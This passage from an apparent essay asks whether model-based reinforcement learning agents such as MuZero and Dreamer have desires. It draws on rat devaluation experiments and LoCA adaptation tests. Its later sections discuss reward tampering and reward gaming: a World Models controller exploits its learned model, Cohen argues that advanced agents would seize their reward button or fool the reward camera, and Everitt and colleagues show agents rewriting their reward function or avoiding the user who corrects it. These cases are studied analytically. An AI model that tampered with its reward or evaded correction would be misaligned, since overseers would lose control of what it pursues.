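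Taken alone, the appeal to history also has the odd consequence that copies lack the functions of the original. If a company installs one set of weights in a thousand robots, none of those robots has learned anything itself, and Butlin says his claims concern particular running systems, not the algorithms they run. He would need to add that a copy inherits its functions, as a newborn animal's heart inherits its function from its ancestors' hearts. That addition is reasonable, since engineers copy a set of weights because it performs well, much as natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped.

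## When the reward changes: tests on rats and on model-based agents

An agent with fixed weights keeps making coffee whether or not anyone still rewards it, but an agent that is still learning can respond when the reward changes, and its response is evidence of what was driving it before. Psychologists have used this idea to test rats since the early 1980s, in a procedure called outcome devaluation.

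### Spoiling the sugar

A rat presses a lever and gets sugar. It may press because it expects sugar and wants some, or because pressing has brought sugar before and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, calls the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Goal-directed behaviour requires knowing that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is currently worth having.

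To test whether a rat's lever pressing is habitual or goal-directed, the experimenter makes the sugar disgusting to the rat, then returns the lever but delivers no sugar. A goal-directed rat should press less, while a habitual rat should press as before, because nothing bad has ever followed a press. The experimenter withholds the sugar because even a habitual rat could learn by trial and error to stop if pressing delivered something disgusting.

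Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, ran a version with two steps. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for water, or the reverse. They then had a single 30-minute session in which the sequence earned a sugar solution. Right afterward, eight of the rats were injected with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so that they would associate the illness with the sugar. The other eight got the same injection six hours later, too late to form that association. Both groups had worked for the sugar at the same rate, performing each action about six times a minute.

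The next day the rats had access to the lever and the chain for half an hour, with no sugar. The rats that associated sugar with illness performed the second action, the one just before the reward, much less than the other rats did (p ≈ 0.004), but they performed the first action just as often.

A second experiment explains this result. Sixteen new rats all had the injection immediately after the sugar session. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half of them drank the sugar solution again and half drank water. In the test that followed, the sugar group performed the first action less than the water group, but the two groups performed the second action equally often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on a stored value for sugar, which a rat updates only by tasting the sugar again. They suggest that the second action depends partly on a different process,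 in which cues that come just before sugar excite the rat directly.

The first action is therefore not a habit, although it looked like one in the first experiment. The rats had no further practice with the lever or the chain between the illness and the test. One group had learned that sugar was now disgusting, and it changed its behaviour as a result.

Other rats are habitual. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that usually chose saccharin over cocaine learned to associate saccharin with illness. Their saccharin intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, which showed that they had learned the aversion. Yet in the test without rewards, they pressed the saccharin lever as much as rats without the aversion. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same result in rats pressing for sugar pellets, but once presses delivered pellets again, the rats with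 the aversion pressed less.

### Salt that was never good

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the opposite and made a disgusting outcome attractive. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, the rat got a squirt of water in its mouth as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the salt water disgusting.

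A reward predictor fitted only to past reward would fail this test. Suppose each squirt of salt water brought an observed reward of −1, so the predictor learned to output −1 for it. If the predictor's input includes no information about sodium, the shortage can't change its output. If the input does include it, the sodium level was about the same throughout training, so the training data couldn't show how it affects the reward for salt. Either way, the prediction would probably stay near −1 until the animal had tasted salt while short of sodium and training had begun to correct it. Planning wouldn't help, because the planner would use the same wrong prediction to score every imagined trajectory that ends in salt.

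The rats must have learned that the lever meant salt, and worked out separately how attractive salt was. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a theory on which the second step needs no learning. An animal has a desired level for each of its needs, and reward is the amount by which an outcome brings it closer to that level:

reward = distance from the desired level before − distance after

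Suppose a rat's desired sodium level is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 2. The reward is the reduction in the rat's distance from the desired level. A rat at 10 ends up at 12, so the reward is 0 − 2 = −2. A rat at 5 ends up at 7, so the reward is 5 − 3 = +2. The reward changes even though the rat has learned nothing about salt in between. Juechems and Summerfield remark that devaluation research has mostly studied how animals learn what leads to what, with little attention to how an outcome loses its value.

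Byrnes uses the salt experiment to illustrate a system with two layers. In the first, the brain learns to predict a plan's effects on the body, such as salt intake. In the second, the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with direct information about the body to work out how desirable the plan is. He says an animal could learn from rewards alone that eating is good when it is hungry and bad when it is full, but it would learn more slowly. He would like future AI systems to have two layers too, partly because a supervisor could then change their goals instantly.

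If Byrnes is right about the brain, the learned part of the rat's motivation is a forecast of *salt*, and the number that makes salt attractive isn't a forecast of anything. Dreamer's reward predictor combines the two layers into one, since it goes straight from an imagined situation to the reward that an outside source is likely to give for it. An engineer could build a Dreamer that predicts its own salt level and applies the formula above to the prediction. It would probably pass the salt test, and nobody could call the output of the formula a mere forecast of reward. (Replacing a reward predictor by hand, as with Plan2Explore, also changes what an agent pursues, but there the change comes from the designers.)

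The salt experiment is limited evidence about desire, though. Gnawing a lever doesn't get a rat any salt, so the rats weren't carrying out a sensible plan. The experiment shows that how strongly a cue attracts a rat can change as soon as the state of its body does, but not that the rats worked out how to get what they lacked.

### A devaluation test for machines

Daw expects an agent that plans with a learned model to behave like a goal-directed animal, because its choices depend on what outcomes are worth now. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test this, called the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. An agent moves about an environment where an episode can end in two places, T1 and T2, and goes through three phases.

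1. The agent starts in all sorts of places. Reaching T1 brings a reward of 4 and reaching T2 brings 2.
2. The reward for T1 drops to 1. The agent now always starts in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it finds out about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent starts all over the environment again, with T1 still worth 1.

The agent is not told that anything has changed. At the beginning of the third phase, it should already head for T2 from most places. With the discount of 0.97 that the researchers used in a small grid world, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 0.74 of its size. From a point ten steps from both ends, T1 was worth 2.9 and T2 1.5, but T1 is now worth only 0.7. An agent with a good model can work this out without going to T1 from that point. An agent that relies on habit will still head for T1, because it has never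 started from there and found the lower reward.

The score is the *LoCA regret*, which measures how much training an agent needs in the third phase before it reliably goes to T2:

regret = sum over tests of (1 − share of runs that reach T2 in time) × training steps between tests

If the agent is tested every 1,000 steps and the shares are 0, 0.5 and then 1 in every later test, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. In the grid world, an agent that stored its model in a table and replanned completely at every step had a regret of 0, even when it learned slowly.

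The researchers tested MuZero on a version of MountainCar with a second ending at the bottom of the hill. Its regret was 2,240 steps with the best of their settings and between 2,460 and 6,120 with the others. MuZero did better than Sarsa(λ), an older agent with no model, which had a regret of 7,300, but it was far from switching at once. MuZero's advantage wasn't just faster learning, because Sarsa(λ) needed slightly less training than MuZero with its best LoCA settings when both learned the second task from scratch.

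Doubling the number of simulations per move to 100 made little difference. Reaching either end takes 80 to 120 steps, so a search from the middle usually stops long before the end and relies on the value function for the rest. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) think this reliance is partly to blame. MuZero updates its values only for situations from games it has played, and in the second phase all its new games take place next to T1. Its reward predictor could have learned that T1 now brings 1 while its values elsewhere still reflected the old reward of 4. We can't tell from the regret alone whether this happened.

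van Seijen and colleagues suspect a related cause, which is that parts of MuZero assume the agent will keep behaving as it has been. They showed the effect in the grid world with agents that predict several steps ahead. An agent whose model predicted one step had a regret of 1,680, and one whose model predicted five steps had a regret of 34,770. The five-step model learned what follows an action when the agent then goes on to T1 as usual, so it had no good prediction for turning round.

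### Old memories of a better reward

Wan and colleagues simplified the test by counting an agent as adaptive if, by the end of the second phase, it came close to the best possible reward from starting points all over the environment. They tested DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and PlaNet, an earlier agent from Hafner and colleagues that chooses its actions by planning with predicted rewards. Both agents controlled a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both did well in the first phase and failed in the second.

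The cause was the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that such agents use to train their world models. When the buffer kept everything, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at T1, because most of the stored data about T1 came from the first phase. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the phase change, DreamerV2 learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

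Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, give a figure for the overestimate. With a large buffer, DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 at the end of the second phase was about 2.5, when the true reward was 1. This is roughly what one would expect if half of its memories of T1 were out of date. If a share p of them are old, a predictor that learns the average will output about

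4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

which is 2.5 when p is one half. T1 will look better than T2 as long as p is more than a third. An arm midway between the two targets then has every reason to go to T1, judging by its own forecasts.

Their fix was to replace old experiences locally. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough from similar situations, the agent deletes the oldest of those. A small network, trained early on, determines which situations count as similar. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the method deletes only the old reward, so the agent can still use the rest of the memory to learn how the arm moves. With this change, the predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, and both agents came close to the best possible performance in the second phase.

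This is better evidence about Dreamer than the failure was. The researchers changed which rewards the predictor learned from but not how the policy learned, and the policy then turned away from T1 even in places the agent hadn't visited since the change. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) tested a narrower intervention. They gave the world model separate reward predictors for separate regions, and after the rewards changed they froze everything in the model except the one predictor that had become wrong. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster this way than with local forgetting, while the ordinary versions failed again. So a corrected reward predictor can redirect Dreamer's behaviour, although the policy doesn't use the predictor when choosing actions.

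The tasks were easy to explore, and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also need better planning.

### Have newer agents outgrown the problem?

More recent agents are much more capable than DreamerV2, but they still have trouble with old memories. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then suddenly doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. When the agent kept all its memories, it never recovered, averaging 256 over the later part of the test after the gravity change and 173 after the motor change. When it deleted most of its old memories at the moment of the change, it averaged 459 and 467. But when gravity increased by only half, the agent that kept its memories returned to about 900, its level before the change, while the one that deleted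 most of them reached only about 716. Yang changed how the body moves but not the reward, so this is closer to giving a rat a stiffer lever than to spoiling its sugar.

DreamerV3 can also fail when its reward predictor is right. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained it on four small puzzle tasks in a row and let it keep every memory. By the end, its score on the second task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs, below the passing score of 0.6. Yet the reward predictor still distinguished successful steps from other steps in that task as well as it had when the agent first learned the task.

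Nijjer then froze the world model and trained only the actor, entirely in imagination. Dreamer's usual method didn't restore the lost skill in any of the three runs. In another version, the frozen reward and value predictors scored imagined trajectories, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter of them. That restored the skill in all three runs. The agent still had the knowledge of what was rewarding, but the actor's usual training hadn't used it. The study and the agent were small, and the test was a return to an old task rather than a change in the reward for one outcome. Still, the result fits the point in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) that the parts of Dreamer learn from different quantities and so respond differently when something changes.

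Other work from 2026 focuses on preventing forgetting or on changes in movement. *ARROW* (2026) gives DreamerV3 a different replay buffer, which helps it keep old skills. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car adapted to a change in how it drove within about 10,000 steps, and it leaves changes of reward to future work. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), research on continual learning hasn't established that an agent can revise what has changed and keep what still holds. LoCA requires both. None of these experiments repeats the LoCA test, so we can't assume that today's agents would fail it as MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 did, but there is no good evidence that an unmodified DreamerV3 would pass.

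### Why an agent might be slow to change

Suppose the kitchen robot's guest gives up coffee. A full cup of coffee now brings a reward of 0, and tea brings 0.5. A week later the robot is still making coffee. It may have a *stale belief* about the reward for coffee. Its reward predictor may instead be right but have no *influence* on what the robot does. Or the robot may have a *stubborn want*, and go after coffee even though it correctly predicts that coffee no longer brings a reward.

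Three measurements separate these explanations.

| Measurement | Stale belief | No influence | Stubborn want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted reward for a cup of coffee | still near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Correct the reward predictor and nothing else | the robot switches to tea | nothing to correct | nothing to correct |
| Take away the usual coffee machine | it finds another way to make coffee | it repeats the old movements or gets stuck | it finds another way to make coffee |

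DreamerV2 with a full buffer had out-of-date reward predictions, and correcting its memories was enough to change its behaviour. The rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again were probably in much the same position when they performed the first action. Nijjer's agent, like the rats that kept pressing for saccharin, had accurate information that didn't influence its behaviour. To show that this is true of a Dreamer, one has to let its policy train in imagination for a while first. Otherwise every Dreamer will seem to ignore its reward predictor, because the policy can't respond until training has changed it.

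MuZero in the LoCA test may not fit the table neatly. If its reward predictor was right but its values were out of date, it would find new routes towards T1, as an agent with a persistent desire to reach T1 would. Someone who places desires in the value function, as Byrnes's account of Go allows, could say that MuZero still wanted to reach T1. A follower of Schroeder would say that it had an outdated expectation. To find out which component was responsible, researchers would have to measure the predicted reward at T1 and the values in the middle of the environment separately, then correct one at a time.

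Wants that outlast an accurate prediction of no reward are hard to find in these agents. Once a Dreamer agent predicts zero reward for coffee, any coffee-making that continues is a leftover habit that further training should remove. For the want itself to persist, the agent would need another source of reward that isn't trained to match the observed reward, such as the formula for salt.

### What passing would show

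Passing the LoCA test is good evidence that what an agent learns about an outcome controls its actions far from that outcome. This should count in the agent's favour on theories that tie desire to action, and on Butlin's view that an agent that searches ahead can act for reasons. Passing doesn't prove that the agent plans, because, as van Seijen and colleagues note, very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. An agent that had been through many such changes in training might simply have learned to go to T2 whenever T1 gives less reward than expected.

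Failing such a test is weaker evidence against goal-directedness than it looks. An agent may fail only because its beliefs are out of date, and someone who walks to a shop that closed yesterday is as goal-directed as someone who walks to an open one. In a discussion on the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one participant says that an agent is less goal-directed if it doesn't adapt its model when the environment changes. That seems wrong for an agent with outdated beliefs, but it is more plausible for one like Nijjer's, which has the right information and can't act on it.

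Success in the LoCA test adds to the worry that Dreamer wants things only as long as they are rewarded. When an experimenter devalues a rat's sugar, the sugar itself comes to taste bad to the rat. In the LoCA test, T1 stays the same and only the reward for reaching it changes. A repaired DreamerV2 still stops going there as soon as its reward predictions catch up. This suggests that it never wanted T1 for its own sake, unless each correction to its reward predictor counts as giving it new desires.

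## When prediction and reward come apart: what the predictor is about

DreamerV2 stopped going to T1 once its predictor had learned to predict the lower reward there. It may have wanted reward and gone to T1 to get it, or it may have wanted T1 itself and then stopped wanting it. To tell these apart, we need cases where an outcome and its usual reward value no longer occur together. In one early case, an agent earned a nearly perfect score in a game simulated entirely by its own model.

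### Monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent on a scene from the video game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. A tiny controller then learned to play inside this model, without playing the real game.

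The model had no reward predictor because the scene gives no explicit reward. The researchers defined the score as the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, so each step inside the model without a predicted death added 1 to the score. The death prediction therefore served as a reward prediction, although it was trained to predict a game event, not a reward.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing in some rounds. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. This does not work in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's data.

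They made the trick harder to find by adding randomness. The model predicts a spread of possible next frames and picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The table gives the average number of steps the agent survived.

| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
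| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, so the agents with the best imagined scores did no better there than chance. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The heading describes the vanishing fireballs better than it describes the score of 2,086, because at a temperature of 0.10 the model's monsters never fired whatever the player did, and the controller needed no clever strategy to survive. The controller also did not plan to fool the model. An evolutionary method kept the versions that survived longest, and nothing in the controller represented the difference between the model and the game.

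We can call the model's forecasts wrong only because they were about the real game. If they had been about the model's own fireballs, 2,086 would have been an excellent result. These forecasts were clearly about the player's death, because training fitted them to that single event. It is harder to tell what a reward predictor is about, because a reward usually comes at the end of a chain of events, and the predictor could be about any of them.

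### A robot with a button

Suppose the kitchen robot gets its reward from a guest, who presses a button whenever there is a full cup. The robot's camera shows both the cup and the button. Two reward predictors would fit everything that has happened so far, one that responds to full cups and one that responds to button presses.

| Event | Cup predictor | Button predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cup is full and the guest presses | 1 | 1 |
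| The cup is empty and nobody presses | 0 | 0 |
| The cup is full and the guest forgets | 1 | 0 |
| The cup is empty and the robot presses | 0 | 1 |

If the robot has experienced only the events in the top two rows, both predictors fit its data equally well. Which one it learns depends on which pattern its network picks up more easily.

If the guest forgets to press the button for one full cup in ten, a predictor that uses only the cup does best by outputting 0.9 for full cups. Its average squared error on those cups is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, while a predictor that uses the button has an error of 0. Occasional honest mistakes are therefore enough for training to push the network towards using the button, even though the robot has never touched it and the guest still wants coffee.

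Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent in this position and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". We send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute that.

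*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which one determines its reward by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it will find that its reward matches the number the camera sees.

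In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the box hypothesis "distal" and the camera hypothesis "proximal". He takes the words from the philosophical problem of distal content, which is to explain why a perception of a cup is about the cup and not the light reaching the eye.

The argument assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do, and can work out when testing them is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis, and that testing means giving up little reward. For the kitchen robot, making coffee earns 1 every three steps, or 100 over the next 300 steps, while holding down the button might earn 300. If the robot gives the button hypothesis a probability of one in ten, the expected gain from a test is about 0.1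 × 200 = 20, and the test takes a step or two away from making coffee. With only five steps left and a probability of one in a billion, the test isn't worthwhile.

Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as not real. He replied that the agent could still hypothesize that reward is whatever the camera sees unless the mark is present. The marks make this proximal hypothesis more complicated without refuting it, though he would like to see whether such methods could make it too complicated for an agent to consider.

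Cohen thinks the argument fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on a planet evaluates chess games, and a program that can only move pieces could hardly test the second one. The same should hold for MuZero in Go. It can't make the scoring program's output differ from the result of the game, so it would play the same way whether it wanted to win or wanted the score.

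### Planning with one predictor or the other

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask which kinds of agent have a reason to interfere with their own reward. They distinguish the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent observes. In their example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes a tile where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles let the agent change the function on its own. An ideal agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates its plans.

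| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for the fact that its later self may follow a different one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if its later self would follow it too | Doesn't avoid the user, and so ends up collecting diamonds |
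| By the intended reward, with the user's corrections as evidence about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the corrections, then collects diamonds |

These conclusions about incentives come from causal diagrams, not from results with trained agents. They also rest on assumptions, including that the reward function scores only the state of the world and not the reward mechanism.

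MuZero and Dreamer resemble the agents in the middle two rows, because they score imagined steps with their current predictor. If the kitchen robot has a cup predictor, it gives a score of 0 to an imagined trajectory in which it presses the button beside an empty cup, so it has no reason to press. If it has a button predictor, it gives the same trajectory a score of 1. The button predictor breaks the assumption because it scores the reward mechanism. Planning with a learned predictor therefore protects against tampering only if the predictor has learned to score the intended outcome instead.

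Even a predictor that starts out tracking cups may change with further training. Suppose the robot leans on the button by accident. It receives a reward of 1 where the cup predictor forecast 0, so training raises the forecast for pressing the button. MuZero's value function also learns directly from the observed reward. The agent in the last row of the table, by contrast, would not treat the accident as evidence about coffee.

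Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that feed the reward function misleading input instead of changing the function, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to the camera lens. One remedy is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image, and they mention that an internal state like MuZero's could serve as such a belief. An agent that has to predict what it will see when the pictures come off has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. Dreamer's reward predictor applies only part of this remedy, because it computes reward from an internal state but learns how to do so from observed reward. If pictures of diamonds raise the observed reward, the predictor will learn to predict reward for them too.

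### Byrnes's reply

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that an agent that plans with a learned model is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. The agent can't query the true reward function about hypothetical cases, so it has to plan using what it has learned from the rewards it has observed. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about agents with a critic. Their plans depend on the learned value function, which approximates the true reward during training but diverges from it in unfamiliar situations.

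What the agent learns to want depends on how the learning procedure assigns credit. If DEDRA is thinking of the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, Byrnes's demon may make her want the signal a little. But anything else she is thinking about, such as food or friends, gets credit too. Byrnes therefore expects any desire for the signal to be weak and to compete with other desires. He thinks a robot controlled with a literal reward button might or might not want to grab the button, though he doesn't recommend controlling one that way.

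Cohen's agent reaches a different result because it holds several hypotheses about the source of its reward and runs experiments to choose between them. Cohen expects this because an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another would have to guess what brings reward and test its guesses to do well from the first few attempts. That is plausible for a very capable agent, but MuZero and Dreamer don't do this. Each has a single reward predictor, adjusts it after errors, and never chooses an action to find out what the reward depends on, so Byrnes's description suits them better. However, Byrnes's argument holds only until the agent presses the button. Once that experience is in the replay buffer, Dreamer's predictor will start to associate reward with the button, without any experiments.

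### Does function settle the content?

Both predictors fit the robot's early data, so something besides fit must determine what a predicted reward is about. One candidate is its function. Tan uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's teleosemantic theory to argue that a simple agent that balances a pole on a cart has representations and constitutes something as a reward.

On Shea's theory, a system has a "task function" when it meets three conditions. It reliably brings about an outcome in varying circumstances. Some stabilising process, such as evolution or learning from feedback, explains why it does so. And it has internal states that correlate with things in the world, and uses these correlations to bring about the outcome.

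The agent in Tan's example keeps the pole up, whether it is tipping left or right, because it has learned to. Its learning signal correlates with the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected. Raising r, the reward term, raises the chance that the agent repeats the action, and swapping r with the expected reward in the formula would teach the agent to prefer actions that bring less reward than expected. Tan concludes that the agent constitutes r as a reward.

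The part of this argument about role also applies to Dreamer. Its predicted reward takes the place of r in Tan's formula, and moving it to the other side of the subtraction would cause the same problem. That part doesn't apply to MuZero's predicted reward, which works as part of an expectation, but Tan's argument that the *expected* reward has content would apply there.

The part about content is weaker. Tan tests the learning signal and the expected reward against Shea's theory in some detail, but the argument for r rests only on its role in learning. Schroeder's theory requires a P, the object of the desire, and here P is r itself, which is a number. Every such agent would then desire reward, and the desire would not be about the pole. Tan does describe the critic as computing r from the pole's new position, in which case P could be that the pole is more upright. But in the standard setup,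 the program that runs the task supplies r, as when MuZero plays Go.

Dreamer's predicted reward is a better subject for Shea's theory, because the agent computes it from a state that represents the cup. Suppose that in 1,000 steps the robot sees 100 full cups, and its predictor gives a high output for 90 of them and for 10 other steps. The chance of a full cup is 10 per cent overall and 90 per cent when the output is high, so the output carries information about full cups. But if the guest presses the button for every full cup and at no other time, the output carries the same amount of information about button presses.

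Shea chooses the correlation that explains the system's success without help from another. A cell in a frog's eye fires when small black objects pass, and also when nutritious flying ones do. Catching small black objects helps the frog only because many of them are food, so on this view the firing is about food. For the robot, one could argue that full cups help only because they lead to button presses, since success in training means getting rewards. The predicted reward would then be about the button. But one could also argue that the robot's function is to fill cups, because its owners keep it for that purpose, which would make the predicted reward about the cup. The theory gives an answer only after someone has decided what the robot's function is, which is close to the question we started with.

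Tan argues that the expected reward represents an action's average payoff, because the agent uses it that way and does well when it is accurate. If an action pays 0 or 1 with equal chances, an estimate of 0.5 is correct even though each reward differs from it by 0.5. By the same reasoning, a predicted reward of 0.7 describes the average reward at that kind of step. It doesn't follow that the agent wants reward, because an agent can use information about one thing to get another, as a shopper uses price tags to choose a coat.

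### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx rejects the assumption that the reward signal is what an agent is after. He begins by requiring that whatever plays the role of reward in us be both simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning and what we are ultimately trying to achieve. If reward is the innate signal for things like food and sex, then love and science are only means to more of that signal, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, we need to explain how we learned those goals, and learning already requires something to aim at.

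His solution is to give the two jobs to different things. A hidden parameter θ fixes how much basic value each step has, written u_θ. The agent never observes θ. It observes signals, whose probabilities depend on θ, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ probability of the signal if θ is true × old belief in θ

The value of an option is then its average value across the hypotheses about θ, weighted by the agent's belief in each. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth and the signals don't systematically mislead it, its estimates converge on the true values.

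Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its guest loves coffee and dislikes tea, or the reverse, and that the guest presses the button after 90% of liked drinks and 10% of disliked ones. The robot serves coffee and the guest presses. The robot's probability that the guest loves coffee rises to (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. If a liked drink has a value of 1 and a disliked one 0, the expected value of serving coffee is now 0.9. If the robot presses the button itself, the signal would occur whichever drink the guest likes, so the robot's beliefs don't change. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source.

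Temporal-difference learning can also reach the true values without Bayes' rule, by treating each signal as if it were the reward. This works if the signal's average at each kind of step equals u_θ. It fails when, for example, basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar.

Only the version with beliefs about θ is protected against self-made rewards. A temporal-difference learner that presses its own button receives a 1 and raises the value of pressing, whatever we say the 1 is evidence of. But the belief version has a drawback, which Everitt and colleagues identify in their similar design, shown in the last row of the table on rocks and diamonds. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its data how signals relate to that reward, and a designer has to specify the relation. Evolution might have done this for us, but de Font-Reaulx's sketch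 doesn't explain how.

The only hidden quantity that MuZero's and Dreamer's predictors estimate is the average of the reward signal. If the guest forgets to press the button for one full cup in ten, a predictor that doesn't observe the button settles at 0.9, averaging out the noise in single rewards. If the guest loves tea but never remembers to press for it, the predictor learns 0 for tea. On de Font-Reaulx's view, an agent that was trying to track basic value would then be mistaken, but by the standard of Dreamer's training this output is perfectly accurate. Dreamer has no hypotheses about θ and no way to treat a reward as misleading. Engineers can judge the evidence on its behalf, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues did when they deleted outdated rewards from the buffer.

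De Font-Reaulx could reply that basic value needn't exist outside the mind. He defines it as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and gives the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, he also allows that standard temporal-difference learning is a special case of his view, in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. Dreamer could count as that special case. But the claim that its rewards are evidence of something further would then explain nothing about Dreamer, because its predictor is fitted only to the signal and its estimates would be the same whether or not the claim were true.

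### Coffee, the button or reward

An agent can still want something other than what it was fitted to. On Schroeder's theory, what the agent wants, P, is whatever it represents when it makes its contribution to the learning signal. A Dreamer robot with a cup predictor learns from imagined full cups, so it wants the cup to be full. If it has a button predictor instead, it wants someone to press the button. This is an odd desire, but a button press is an event in the kitchen, just as pouring coffee is.

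To want to be *rewarded*, the robot would also have to represent its own reward as such, and DreamerV3 receives observed reward only as a training target, not as an input. UNREAL does take its last reward as an input, so it is better placed to represent being rewarded. A Dreamer robot doesn't aim at high outputs from its own predictor either. If it imagined tampering with the predictor to make it always output 1, its present predictor would score that future 0 because the cup in it is empty.

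The accident gave the robot a new want. Before it, the robot had the cup predictor, and would have learned nothing from imagining a press and a lot from imagining a full cup. Someone might object that the robot wanted the button all along, since it starts pressing as soon as it discovers that pressing brings reward. The same might be said of Pober's Marge and frog legs. But the pull towards reward belongs to the training procedure, which keeps replacing the robot's wants with ones that bring more reward.

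If so, the want should stay the same when that procedure stops. Dreamer 4 is nearly such a case, because its reward predictor stays fixed while its policy keeps learning. Later rewards therefore can't shift its interest from wooden logs to whatever makes the event log record one. The drawback, which Ha and Schmidhuber's controller also faced, is that a fixed predictor keeps its mistakes.
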